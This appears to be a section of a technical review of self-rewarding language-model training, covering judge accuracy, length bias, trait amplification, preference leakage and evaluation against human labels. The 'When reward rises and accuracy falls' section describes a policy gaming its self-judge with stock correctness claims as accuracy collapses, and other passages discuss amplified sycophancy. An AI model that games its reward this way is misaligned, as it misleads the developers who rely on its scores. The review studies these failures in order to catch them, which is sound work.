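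### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In the standard example, Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, together with the 1,630 examples of grading. A separate, fixed model then wrote new prompts. The trained model answered them and graded its own answers on the five-point scheme, which produced 3,964 pairs for DPO. The model trained on those pairs produced 6,942 pairs for the next round. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is the supervised training, so the model trained on its own grades twice.

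| Measure | Seed model | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average response length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Pairs ranked in the same order as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

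The answers became more appealing. On 256 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the second-round model's answer 48% of the time and the first-round model's 12% of the time, and judged the rest ties. Three of the researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one, and found that the advantage over a baseline grew with each round.

It is less clear that the answers improved in other ways. The average response more than doubled in length, and the win rates are not corrected for length. On the table's two tests with answer keys, accuracy fell slightly in both rounds. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts had little to do with the skills these tests measure. They also found smaller gains in mathematics and reasoning than in other areas, and conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

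The judge's improvement is the most interesting claim, since a better judge would let later rounds supply better labels than earlier ones. But most of the improvement came from human-provided grading examples. Adding them to the supervised training raised agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two self-judged rounds added only 3 points more. The test set contains roughly 500 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of almost 2 points. Other measures of agreement mostly rose too, so the judge probably did not get worse, but it is hard to conclude more from one training run.

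The cycle also had some outside supervision. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the model's answers with those from the previous checkpoint, and Yuan and colleagues used these comparisons to decide when to stop training. The results therefore don't show what happens when training relies only on the model's own scores.

### Training the judge as well

The original method trains the model to judge only at the seed stage. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds judge training to later rounds by having the model compare its own gradings. For each prompt, the model writes seven responses and grades each up to eleven times. It then compares pairs of gradings, in both orders, for the response whose grades vary most, and decides which grading in each pair follows the marking scheme better. The best and worst gradings form a preference pair that trains the model as a judge, alongside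 the usual pairs that train it as a writer.

Suppose ten gradings give response B four points, and an eleventh gives it two because it contains the false claim that the Moon does not rotate. If the model correctly ranks the eleventh grading above the others, DPO makes such gradings more likely. But if none of the eleven gradings accounts for the error, no pair of them can train the model to detect it. The method can therefore make a judge more reliable where its verdicts already vary, but it does not add knowledge that the judge never uses in its gradings.

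The researchers also changed how they select responses, to stop answers from growing longer. Among responses with scores close to the highest, they choose the shortest, and among those close to the lowest, they reject the longest. If scores run from 3 to 5 and "close" means within a tenth of that range, the chosen response is the shortest one scoring at least 4.8. They applied the same length control to the ordinary self-rewarding method to make the comparison fair. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama 3 8B.

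| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length control | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Meta-rewarding | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

Average length hardly changed with either method, so longer answers do not explain the gains. The ordinary cycle added 10 points without any judge training, and judge training added another 4. Almost all of those 4 points appeared in the last round, although the researchers had stopped training the judge after the second. Better judging may take time to affect the answers, or the last result may be due to chance. As before, the model began with grading examples built from human rankings.

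In mathematics, a model can judge individual solution steps rather than whole answers. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues had the model compare candidate next steps and trained it on the resulting preferences. This suits multi-step problems, where a single grade for the whole solution does not show which step went wrong.

### What the theory guarantees

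In January 2026, a mathematical account appeared of why the cycle might work. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, define the reward as the model's own log-probability for a response, $r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, where $t$ is the number of the round. Each round uses the current model as the reference model. Putting this reward into the known solution from which DPO starts gives the ideal next model:

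$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_t(x,y)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

Each round raises all the probabilities to a power greater than one and rescales them to add up to one. Responses that were already likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

Fu and colleagues track this with a quantity they call the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

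where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's own most likely response to prompt $x$. The number is 1 for a model that is certain of every response and very large for one that spreads its probability widely. They prove that a single round can fail when the number is large. In hard cases, the share of prompts on which the model still gives its favourite response a probability of at most one half is at least about

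$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

for $n$ training pairs and $|\Pi|$ candidate models. Long answers make this a serious obstacle. If no token in a 100-token answer has a probability above 90%, the whole answer has a probability below 0.003%, and $\kappa_0$ is about 38,000 or more. Over many rounds, however, the influence of the starting model shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

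The theorem guarantees that the model becomes more confident in its most likely response, whether or not that response is right. Suppose a model answers the Moon question with the misconception 60% of the time and correctly 40% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the misconception rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. The condition number falls from 1.67 to 1.04, which counts as success under the theorem. If the starting figures were reversed, the same process would make the model correct 96% of the time. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that log-probability works well as a reward in reasoning tasks, where a model's most likely answer is often correct.

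These results do not carry over to written grades, because the proof requires the reward to be the log-probability, so that the response with the highest reward is also the most likely one. A written grade comes from a separate prompt, and the response with the highest grade may be unlikely. Training on grades can then lower the probability of the response that was previously most likely, and the grading may change from round to round in ways the theorem does not describe. The proof also does not cover the implicit reward, which subtracts the reference model's log-probability. The theory therefore does not explain the results of Yuan and colleagues, although results of that kind motivated it.

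*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) includes a convergence proof that does cover implicit rewards, but its guarantee is weaker. Each round has two steps: the developer labels every pair in the order that the model's implicit rewards already favour, then trains on those labels. Neither step can raise the loss, so the procedure converges. It would do so whatever the model's biases, because the first step always picks the labels that the model finds easiest to fit, so a falling training loss is not evidence that the labels are good.

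### Do traits grow from round to round?

A model with a slight tendency to flatter might become more flattering each time it trains on its own output. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call "bliss". They gave a model a trait by training it on a small seed dataset, then trained a series of models on text written by their predecessors. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers for the trait from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth cycle or later.

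Traits mostly persisted or faded when models simply imitated their predecessors, with each cycle starting again from the initial model. In the document experiments, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. Amplification was also rare with chat responses, and it was fragile. In one case, a trait that grew with 24 examples in the seed dataset decayed with 26. When Roe and colleagues repeated that kind of run from the same seed model with new random seeds, superstitious optimism never grew again in ten attempts, while sycophancy grew in five of ten.

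DPO gave a different result. The chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. When each cycle continued from the last checkpoint, the optimistic and mystical traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. GPT-4o-mini still rated most answers as coherent, though in some runs the sentences became very short and repetitive. When each cycle instead restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly did not grow. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and the growth stopped after the second cycle.

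This is probably because each DPO round moves the model away from the initial model and towards its latest output. Without a restart, these shifts can accumulate. Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding also continue from the last checkpoint, as in the riskier version of the experiment.

But no model judged the responses in these experiments. Roe and colleagues imposed the preference for newer outputs to imitate users who consistently prefer them. In a self-judging pipeline, both responses usually come from the same model, so they differ less in any trait than the responses in Roe and colleagues' pairs. A trait can then grow only if the judge tends to favour it. Judges do seem to favour length, and the growth in response length from 1,092 to 2,552 under Yuan and colleagues' method looks like the result of a real judge amplifying that trait. Flattery could plausibly grow too, because there is evidence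 that a judge can reward it despite written principles, but Roe and colleagues' experiments do not test this. They also used small models, small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait.

### When reward rises and accuracy falls

The clearest case of collapse comes from a task with known answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K arithmetic problems, using reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. After the model had solved a problem, they prompted it with the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability of "Yes".

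At first this worked almost as well as rewarding the model for matching the answer key, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training much longer, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and some repeated the final answer over and over. The policy had learned to produce text that raises the probability of "Yes" whether or not the answer is right.

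Rentschler and Roberts also tried frozen models as judges. With two of them, accuracy still peaked and then declined, so the cause was not simply that the same model was both writer and judge. They then averaged the verdicts of four models, three of them frozen. This made the reward smoother, but the policy learned phrases that most of the four accepted, and accuracy collapsed again.

Giving the evaluator a small number of known answers helped much more. Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for some of the training prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the prompts, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%. They suggest that the known answers keep the evaluator's judgements of correctness from drifting.

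The form of the reward may explain why so few anchored prompts were enough. Once the evaluator gives almost every solution a probability of "Yes" near 100%, almost all the rewards are close to zero. Training uses only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, so these prompts hardly affect the policy any more. On anchored prompts, where the evaluator is given the right answer, a wrong solution might get a 1% probability of "Yes" and a reward of −4.6, while a correct one still gets nearly zero. These few prompts could then supply much of the remaining signal. If this is the reason, anchoring 1% of prompts might not be enough for DPO on preference pairs, where the loss depends on the margin rather than the size of the judge's score.

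Preference training isn't necessarily safe just because its published runs rarely collapse. Those runs usually last two to four rounds, and Rentschler and Roberts saw large gains before the decline. A similar decline could also go unnoticed on open-ended prompts, which have no answer key, because the outside judge may reward the same phrases.

### Keeping the training questions varied

A model that writes its own training questions can run out of new ones. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, using two copies of a model, one to write questions and the other to solve them. The questioner earns the most reward for questions that the solver gets right about half the time. In R-Zero, the version without outside data, the solver's most common answer counts as correct.

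R-Zero's questions quickly became more alike. A diversity score based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. The score then recovered only because the questions had become very long, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. The questions also became harder, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to their length.

Their own version, R-Few, adds a little outside data. The questioner gets zero to five example questions from a small pool each time it writes, and the solver trains on the pool as well as on the new questions. Diversity and length then stayed stable. The table gives average scores over nine mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. General-Reasoner, the comparison in the last row, trained on the full 232,000-example dataset from which R-Few draws its pool.

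| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no outside examples | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the dataset | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the dataset | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, whole dataset | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came without outside examples. The pool added between 1.4 and 3 points, and its main benefit may be keeping the process stable. It counts only loosely as human supervision, since the examples come from a dataset mined from the web, and even 1% of that dataset is about 2,300 questions. The benchmarks all have checkable answers, so the results don't show whether a pool of this size would keep essays or advice equally varied, but showing the model a few outside prompts is easy enough to try.

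Some laboratories combine checkable and open-ended tasks. In its 2025 report on the model Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes training in which the model judges its own answers to open-ended prompts against written rubrics. The company keeps updating the model's judgement with results from tasks whose answers a program can check. This extends anchoring to prompts that have no answer key, but it relies on skill at judging checkable answers carrying over to judging tone and usefulness.

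### Replaying earlier pairs

Preference training can be anchored by mixing pairs from the original dataset into every round. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in DICE, the method presented in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. DICE starts with a model that has already had one round of DPO. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the ones with the highest and lowest implicit rewards form a pair. These new pairs make up half of the training data in each round, and the other half comes from the original dataset.

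DICE also subtracts a length penalty from the implicit reward. It searches for the penalty that brings chosen and rejected responses closest in length. In the first round with Zephyr 7B, this cut the average difference from 1,031 characters to 21. The next table shows how the two safeguards affected Zephyr's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one round, starting from 12.7%.

| Training data | No length penalty | Fitted penalty | Twice the fitted penalty |
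|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs only | 13.3 | 18.9 | 14.4 |
| Half new, half earlier pairs | 15.9 | 19.0 | 14.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the length penalty. Once it was in place, adding the earlier pairs contributed only 0.1 points in the first round. They may matter more in later rounds, since an equal mix of earlier and fresh pairs gave the best result after two rounds, 20.7%, of the five proportions tested. Training only on earlier pairs worked less well than including fresh ones. After two rounds, it had lowered Zephyr's win rate to under 5%. It raised Llama 3 8B's from 18.2% to 22.5%, but DICE raised it to 27.6%.

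Chen and colleagues describe the replayed data as human preferences, but it comes from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. The experiment therefore supports replaying trusted outside labels, but it doesn't show whether human labels would work better or worse. They also report no further improvement after three rounds, so replay did not remove the limit seen with other methods.

DICE's choice of reference model may contribute to that limit. After the first round, DICE computes the implicit reward by comparing the latest model with the one just before it. The reward then reflects only what the last round changed, and half of that round's labels came from the model itself. Kim and colleagues got better results in a one-round test by keeping the original model as the reference. It would be useful to know whether doing the same would let DICE improve for more rounds.

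### Discounting labels that change

If two successive models disagree about a pair, at least one of them is wrong or the responses are nearly equal. Wang and colleagues use this in CREAM, where the current model and the previous one rank the same responses by implicit reward. The more often the rankings agree, the more the developer trusts the labels. CREAM measures this consistency as a number $C$ between 0 and 1, and sets $\alpha = 1 - C$ in the soft-label loss for doubtful pairs. At a consistency of 0.8, training stops widening the margin at about 1.4. Wang and colleagues show that adding a penalty for confident preferences to ordinary DPO gives the same loss. The method needs no outside judge and suits small models that are poor at written grading. They report more consistent rewards and better performance than with plain self-rewarding.

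The previous model is a convenient second judge, but it is not independent of the current one, so a wrong label that both models favour keeps its full strength. Disagreement between the models can also weaken a correct label when the current model has only just learned to prefer the better response. The method therefore protects against random errors and near-ties more than against a bias that both models share, and consistency between the models will be highest when the model has stopped changing.

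### Restarting and stopping

The results of Roe and colleagues are a good reason to restart from the initial model each round, at least where a trait might build up. However, restarting also discards useful changes that the latest pairs do not contain. A developer could collect the pairs from every round and train the initial model on all of them, though Roe and colleagues did not test this. They recommend limiting the number of DPO cycles that build on one another, a compromise between restarting every round and never restarting.

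Stopping early is simpler, but it needs a signal from outside the cycle. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 for this, and Rentschler and Roberts point out that a developer could stop the GSM8K run at its peak by tracking accuracy on held-out problems. The model's own reward would not have shown when to stop, because it was still rising when accuracy collapsed. Early stopping also leaves the judge as easy to exploit as before, so the same decline can happen again when training resumes.

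Before adding another round, a developer should also check that self-judgement produced the gain from the last one, since more training alone may have been enough. *RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of control. The model revises the written criteria that accompany its preference pairs during training, while a second copy trains for the same additional round with the old criteria. Revising the criteria had mixed effects compared with keeping the old ones, even though the feedback behind the revision came partly from the test questions. A developer of a self-judging pipeline could run an equivalent control by training one copy on newly judged pairs and another on the same responses with labels from the previous round's judge.

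### What to watch in each round

No single measurement covers all of these failures, and some look like progress at first. The table lists signals that a developer can record after every round on a fixed set of prompts.

| Signal | Warning sign | What it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own scores beside an outside score | Own scores rise while the outside score stays flat or falls | The policy is exploiting errors in the judge |
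| Accuracy on questions with known answers | Accuracy falls while win rates rise | Answers are becoming more appealing but less correct |
| Length of responses, and of chosen compared with rejected ones | Steady growth, or a large gap within pairs | The judge favours length |
| Agreement with human labels on held-out pairs | Agreement falls | The next round's labels will be worse |
| Agreement between this round's and last round's verdicts on the same pairs | Many verdicts change | Labels are unstable, or the judge is still learning |
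| Share of tied grades | The share rises | The scale no longer separates the responses |
| Variety of responses or questions, compared at equal length | Variety falls | The model is settling on familiar material |
| Sentence length and stock phrases | Sentences shrink, or claims of correctness multiply | Early collapse that a coherence score can miss |
| Flattery, confidence and similar traits | Scores drift away from the initial model's | A trait is growing |

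The first signal works only on a random sample of responses, because those selected for training usually have scores that are too high. Traits should be compared with those of the initial model, not just those of the previous round. A rise of 4 points per round could be mistaken for noise each time, but after four rounds the total would be 16 points, more than the 15 that Roe and colleagues count as amplification.

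## Testing the pipeline against human-labelled data

Human labels can show whether a model's verdicts on preference pairs match people's. Finding out whether people like the answers of a model trained on the refined data takes a separate experiment. Many studies of self-refinement never run that experiment with people. Yu and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 compare answers from models trained with Sr-DPO and DPO.

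### Measuring agreement with people

The simplest measure is accuracy on held-out pairs, human-labelled pairs that the developer has not used for training or for choosing prompts and thresholds. Yuan and colleagues report 81.7% on this measure for their final judge. With 1,000 held-out pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 1.4 points, so small changes from round to round may be noise.

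Accuracy can look high for trivial reasons. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement that two judges would reach by chance if each kept their usual mix of verdicts but chose independently:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose each pair contains a draft and its revision, and people prefer the revision 85% of the time. A judge that always picks the revision has an accuracy of 85% but a kappa of 0, because its verdicts carry no information about individual pairs. Kappa is 0 here only if the developer records each verdict as "draft" or "revision". If the developer shuffles the order and records "first" or "second" instead, chance agreement is 50% and the same verdicts give a kappa of 0.70.

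The kappa for a given rate of raw agreement also depends on the number of options. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had three language researchers compare 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. They excluded one of the three under quality criteria set in advance. The other two gave the same verdict on 66.5% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.48. With only two equally common options, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.33.

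When nearly all the labels are the same, kappa and similar chance-corrected measures can be very low even though people rarely disagree. In the human ratings that Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected, for example, all three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters, averaged only 0.28. It is therefore best to report raw agreement, a chance-corrected measure and the mix of labels together.

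### How accurate could a perfect judge be?

People disagree about many pairs, so no judge can match every label. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) sets out the usual assumption that one annotator's label is a random draw from the population's preferences. If 80% of people prefer response A, a judge that always picks A will match a single annotator 80% of the time, but two random annotators will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A judge can therefore agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, even if it has no information that they lack.

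The ceiling also depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs. Suppose two people agree on 75% of pairs. If every pair is equally contentious, a perfect judge would match 85% of single labels. If half the pairs are unanimous and people split evenly on the rest, it would match only 75%. The developer needs several labels per pair in at least part of the test set to tell these cases apart.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used Google's PaLM 2 to label pairs of summaries and found that the model's labels matched human labels 78% of the time. They compare this with an earlier estimate that people agree with each other on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same dataset. But the 78% covers only pairs where the annotators were highly confident, which are probably easier to label. Even if the two sets of pairs were equally difficult, 78% could be well below the highest achievable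 agreement.

### Whose labels are in the dataset?

Comparing the pipeline's judgements with a dataset's labels measures how well it agrees with whoever wrote those labels. People labelled HH-RLHF, choosing the more informative and honest reply in one part of the dataset and the safer reply in the other. UltraFeedback was labelled by GPT-4.

A test on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, can show whether a model's own verdicts can replace GPT-4's. That is useful if the developer would otherwise buy GPT-4's labels, but it doesn't show which of the two agrees better with human judgement. If the model corrects one of GPT-4's mistakes, the test counts the correction as an error. HH-RLHF avoids this problem because people labelled it, but it dates from 2022 and its replies come from much weaker models. A judge could do well on those pairs and still fail on a current model's pairs, which are closer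 in quality.

Newer datasets also need to be checked against human labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a language model to score responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and compares ways of choosing which responses to pair. It also trains models on the original UltraFeedback pairs as a baseline. Because models labelled both datasets, these experiments can rank the selection methods but don't show how either dataset compares with human labels.

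Some test sets mix human labels with model labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 software directories, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model. A developer who reports a single accuracy figure for such a set should also report accuracy on the human-labelled part alone.

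### Why better verdicts may not give a better model

Suppose people prefer the longer response in half of all pairs. One judge is right 70% of the time and makes its mistakes at random. A second judge is always right when the longer response is better but guesses when the shorter one is better, so it is right 75% of the time. The second judge also picks the longer response 75% of the time, so training on its labels would reward length as strongly as quality. The first judge picks the longer response only half the time, and its random errors weaken the learned preference without reversing it. Its labels could well train the better model despite being less accurate.

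Lee and colleagues found a case in which the labels' accuracy did not match their usefulness. They trained two policies that differed only in the prompt given to PaLM 2 for labelling. The pipeline included an intermediate reward model trained on the labels.

| Measure | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2's labels that match human labels | 76.1% | 78.0% |
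| Reward model's accuracy on held-out human pairs | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Share of comparisons that the final policy won | 41% | 59% |

People preferred the policy whose reward model was less accurate, and still chose it 55% of the time after a correction for length. A developer who selected a policy by reward model accuracy would therefore have picked the one people liked less. The accuracy of the labels did predict which policy people preferred, so the result doesn't show that agreement is worthless. Lee and colleagues also caution that they compared only two policies.

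### Designing the comparison

To find out whether refined data trains a better model, the developer has to train several models from the same starting point and let people compare them. A suitable experiment for the earlier filter, which kept 6,200 of 10,000 pairs, would have four arms.

| Arm | Training data | What a comparison with the self-refined arm tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | All 10,000 original pairs | Whether the filter is worth using |
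| Self-refined | The 6,200 pairs that the policy's verdicts leave | – |
| Random subset | 6,200 original pairs chosen at random | Whether the choice of pairs matters, or only their number |
| External judge | The 6,200 pairs that an unrelated model disputes least | Whether the policy's own verdicts do better than another model's |

All four arms draw on the same prompts, and the last three have the same number of pairs. Every arm should also get the same number of training steps and the same amount of tuning for $\beta$ and the learning rate, since an untuned baseline is easy to beat. Relabelling and rewriting keep every pair, so all arms can have 10,000 pairs when testing these methods. The random arm then needs a different form, and could reverse as many labels as the policy did, but choose them at random.

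The models then answer new prompts, and people compare the answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them. These raters should not be the people who labelled the training data, because they would tend to favour the model trained on their own quirks. They also need enough time and knowledge to spot errors. A hurried rater who prefers response B in the Moon example would reward a model for learning the misconception.

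Asking about correctness separately from overall preference helps reveal weaknesses in the pipeline. In *HRLAIF* (2024), ChatGPT labelled pairs less accurately on some kinds of task than on others, and the reward model trained on its labels was poor at judging correctness. People still preferred the language model's answers more often after training, so that weakness would have been easy to miss with only a preference question.

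### Comparisons with human-labelled data

Lee and colleagues made the most careful comparison so far. They trained one policy by reinforcement learning from human feedback and another by reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the labels. Both policies were the smallest PaLM 2 model, and the labeller was the largest. They had people rank the answers, then used a statistical model to estimate the win rates if the answers had been equally long. The table gives the results for summaries of Reddit posts.

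| Comparison | Win rate | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels over starting model | 73% | 61% |
| AI labels over starting model | 71% | 59% |
| AI labels over human labels | 50% | 47% |
| AI labels from a model of the policy's size over starting model | 68% | 59% |
| Direct AI scores over starting model | 74% | 65% |

The policies trained on AI and human labels also performed about equally in helpful dialogue, where the one trained on AI labels won 52% of comparisons, or 50% after the correction. In harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of answers harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, compared with 76% from the policy trained on human labels. These results show that a strong model's labels can substitute for human ones on these tasks. However, the whole study collected about 2,000 rating instances over several comparisons, too few to rule out a difference of a few percentage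 points in each.

The last two rows of the table are closer to self-judgement. The small labeller matched human labels only 62.7% of the time, and it favoured the same position in 56% of pairs when the order changed. Averaging the two orders cancels much of that bias. Against the starting model, the policy trained on the small labeller's labels did almost as well as the one trained on the large model's labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests training can average out a weak judge's errors when they are mostly random.

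With direct scores, the labeller grades each answer from 1 to 10 during training, without a separate reward model. For helpful dialogue, the labeller was the same model that the policy started from, so no stronger model was involved. People preferred the trained policy to the starting model 66% of the time, compared with 64% for the policy trained on human labels. This is the study's best evidence that self-judgement can compete with human labels, but it is indirect because Lee and colleagues report no head-to-head comparison between the two trained policies. They also used reinforcement learning, and DPO might produce different results from the same scores.

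Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*, tested self-refined data with DPO. Their model infers a user's personality, feelings and situation from the conversation, then revises its reply to fit. The draft becomes the rejected response and the revision the chosen one. In a separate test, they replaced the revision with a reply written by a person or by GPT-4o, so people wrote responses rather than labelling pairs of existing ones. The table gives scores for Llama 3 8B after two rounds.

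| Source of chosen responses | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 11.3 | 10.4 | 72.8 |
| People | 17.0 | 15.9 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4o | 17.4 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
| The model's own revisions | 16.7 | 13.0 | 83.0 |

BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a human-written reference, and Distinct-2 measures how varied its word pairs are. Self-refined data did worst of the three on every measure, though it was close on BLEU. Ye and colleagues argue that self-refinement keeps improving because each round produces new revisions, while the human replies stay fixed. Their results only partly support this. In the second round, BLEU-2 rose more with the human replies than with the revisions, and the self-refined model's answers became less varied.

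None of these measures shows which answers people would prefer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) calls BLEU and ROUGE ineffective for open-ended questions, and Ye and colleagues warn that such measures correlate poorly with human judgement in emotional support. People also wrote the reference replies, which probably favours the model trained on human replies. Ye and colleagues had 50 undergraduates and four graduate students talk to their models, and the students rated the self-refined versions higher than the version before self-refinement. But they did not rate the models trained on human or GPT-4o replies, so their ratings can't show how those models compare with the self-refined ones.

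### Sharing the labelling between people and models

Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on both human and AI labels, but simply adding AI labels to a large set of human ones brought no benefit. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone, and raters had no significant preference between the two policies.

Having people label only the pairs that the model is likely to get wrong seems more promising. *RLTHF* (2025) has a language model label every pair and trains a reward model on the result. The reward model's scores then help identify pairs that the language model has probably mislabelled, and people relabel those. The aim is to match the quality of full human annotation with a fraction of the work. A self-refinement pipeline could similarly send people the pairs on which its scoring methods disagree,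 but it would miss any pair that they all misjudge in the same way. Having people also check a small random sample would catch some of these.

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, used data to learn which pairs people should label and which a model should. They collected both human and model labels for about 10,000 pairs and trained a predictor of how well a reward model would perform if trained on any given mixture of the two. The mixture selected with this predictor gave better results on RewardBench than either kind of label alone. This shows that it matters which pairs people label. But RewardBench tests reward models, and as the two labelling prompts showed, a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy.

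People can also improve a model's labels indirectly. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the prompt for each new pair includes similar pairs that people have already labelled. In the Moon example, a labelled pair about why Mercury doesn't always show the same face to the Sun might lead the judge to account for rotation. Several strong models vote on each new pair, with the order of the responses randomised, and a human-labelled validation set is used as a check after each iteration.

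### Why the judge must be unrelated

Human ratings are expensive, so most developers use a language model for at least part of the final evaluation. This evaluator should not be the model that judged the training data. If that judge gives higher scores to a confident tone, the policy will have learned to write in one, and the judge's scores will then show an improvement. For a self-refined model, this rules out using the policy or its earlier versions as the evaluator. It also rules out closely related models, because a bias can pass from one model to another through training data.

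*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a smaller student model was trained on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. For each pair of students, the leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with the average of its win rates under both teachers. The score is the percentage by which the first exceeds the second, averaged over the two students. If the average win rate is 50%, a score of 20% means that a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does.

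The next table shows the scores for Mistral 7B models trained on data generated by GPT-4o and Gemini. The judges vary in how closely they are related to those two models.

| Relation between the writer of the training data and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
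| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It was also much lower, at 5.2%, when the large models only labelled pairs for DPO than when they wrote the answers that the students imitated. A pipeline that filters or relabels is therefore probably at less risk than one that trains on text the judge has written. Still, a score of 5.2% would move a win rate from 50% to 52.6%, which is about half the size of a true improvement from 50% to 55%.

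Hiding which model wrote each answer doesn't solve the problem. The judges did little better than guess when asked to recognise their own students' answers, and some did worse. But a simple classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the answers contain signs of which teacher trained the student. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove differences in style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

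This bias also affects some of the results in earlier sections. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The bias largely cancels out when all the models in a comparison were trained on labels from the same source, but the judge may favour a model trained on GPT-4's labels over one trained on its own labels or human ones.

In a study published in September 2026, Awuni and colleagues looked for family bias without any shared training data. Models from four families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, judged one another's answers to 194 prompts. No model judged its own answers, only those of a larger or smaller model in its own family or of a model from another family, which separates family bias from self-preference.

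Qwen judges gave Qwen answers 16 points more support than they gave other families' answers, but Qwen also wrote the best answers, so that gap doesn't isolate favouritism. To remove the effect of quality, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen answers got 62.0% support from Qwen judges and 54.4% from other judges, a lift of 7.6 points. The lift was positive for all four families, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and averaged 6.7. Accounting for human verdicts did not reduce it, although those verdicts were noisy.

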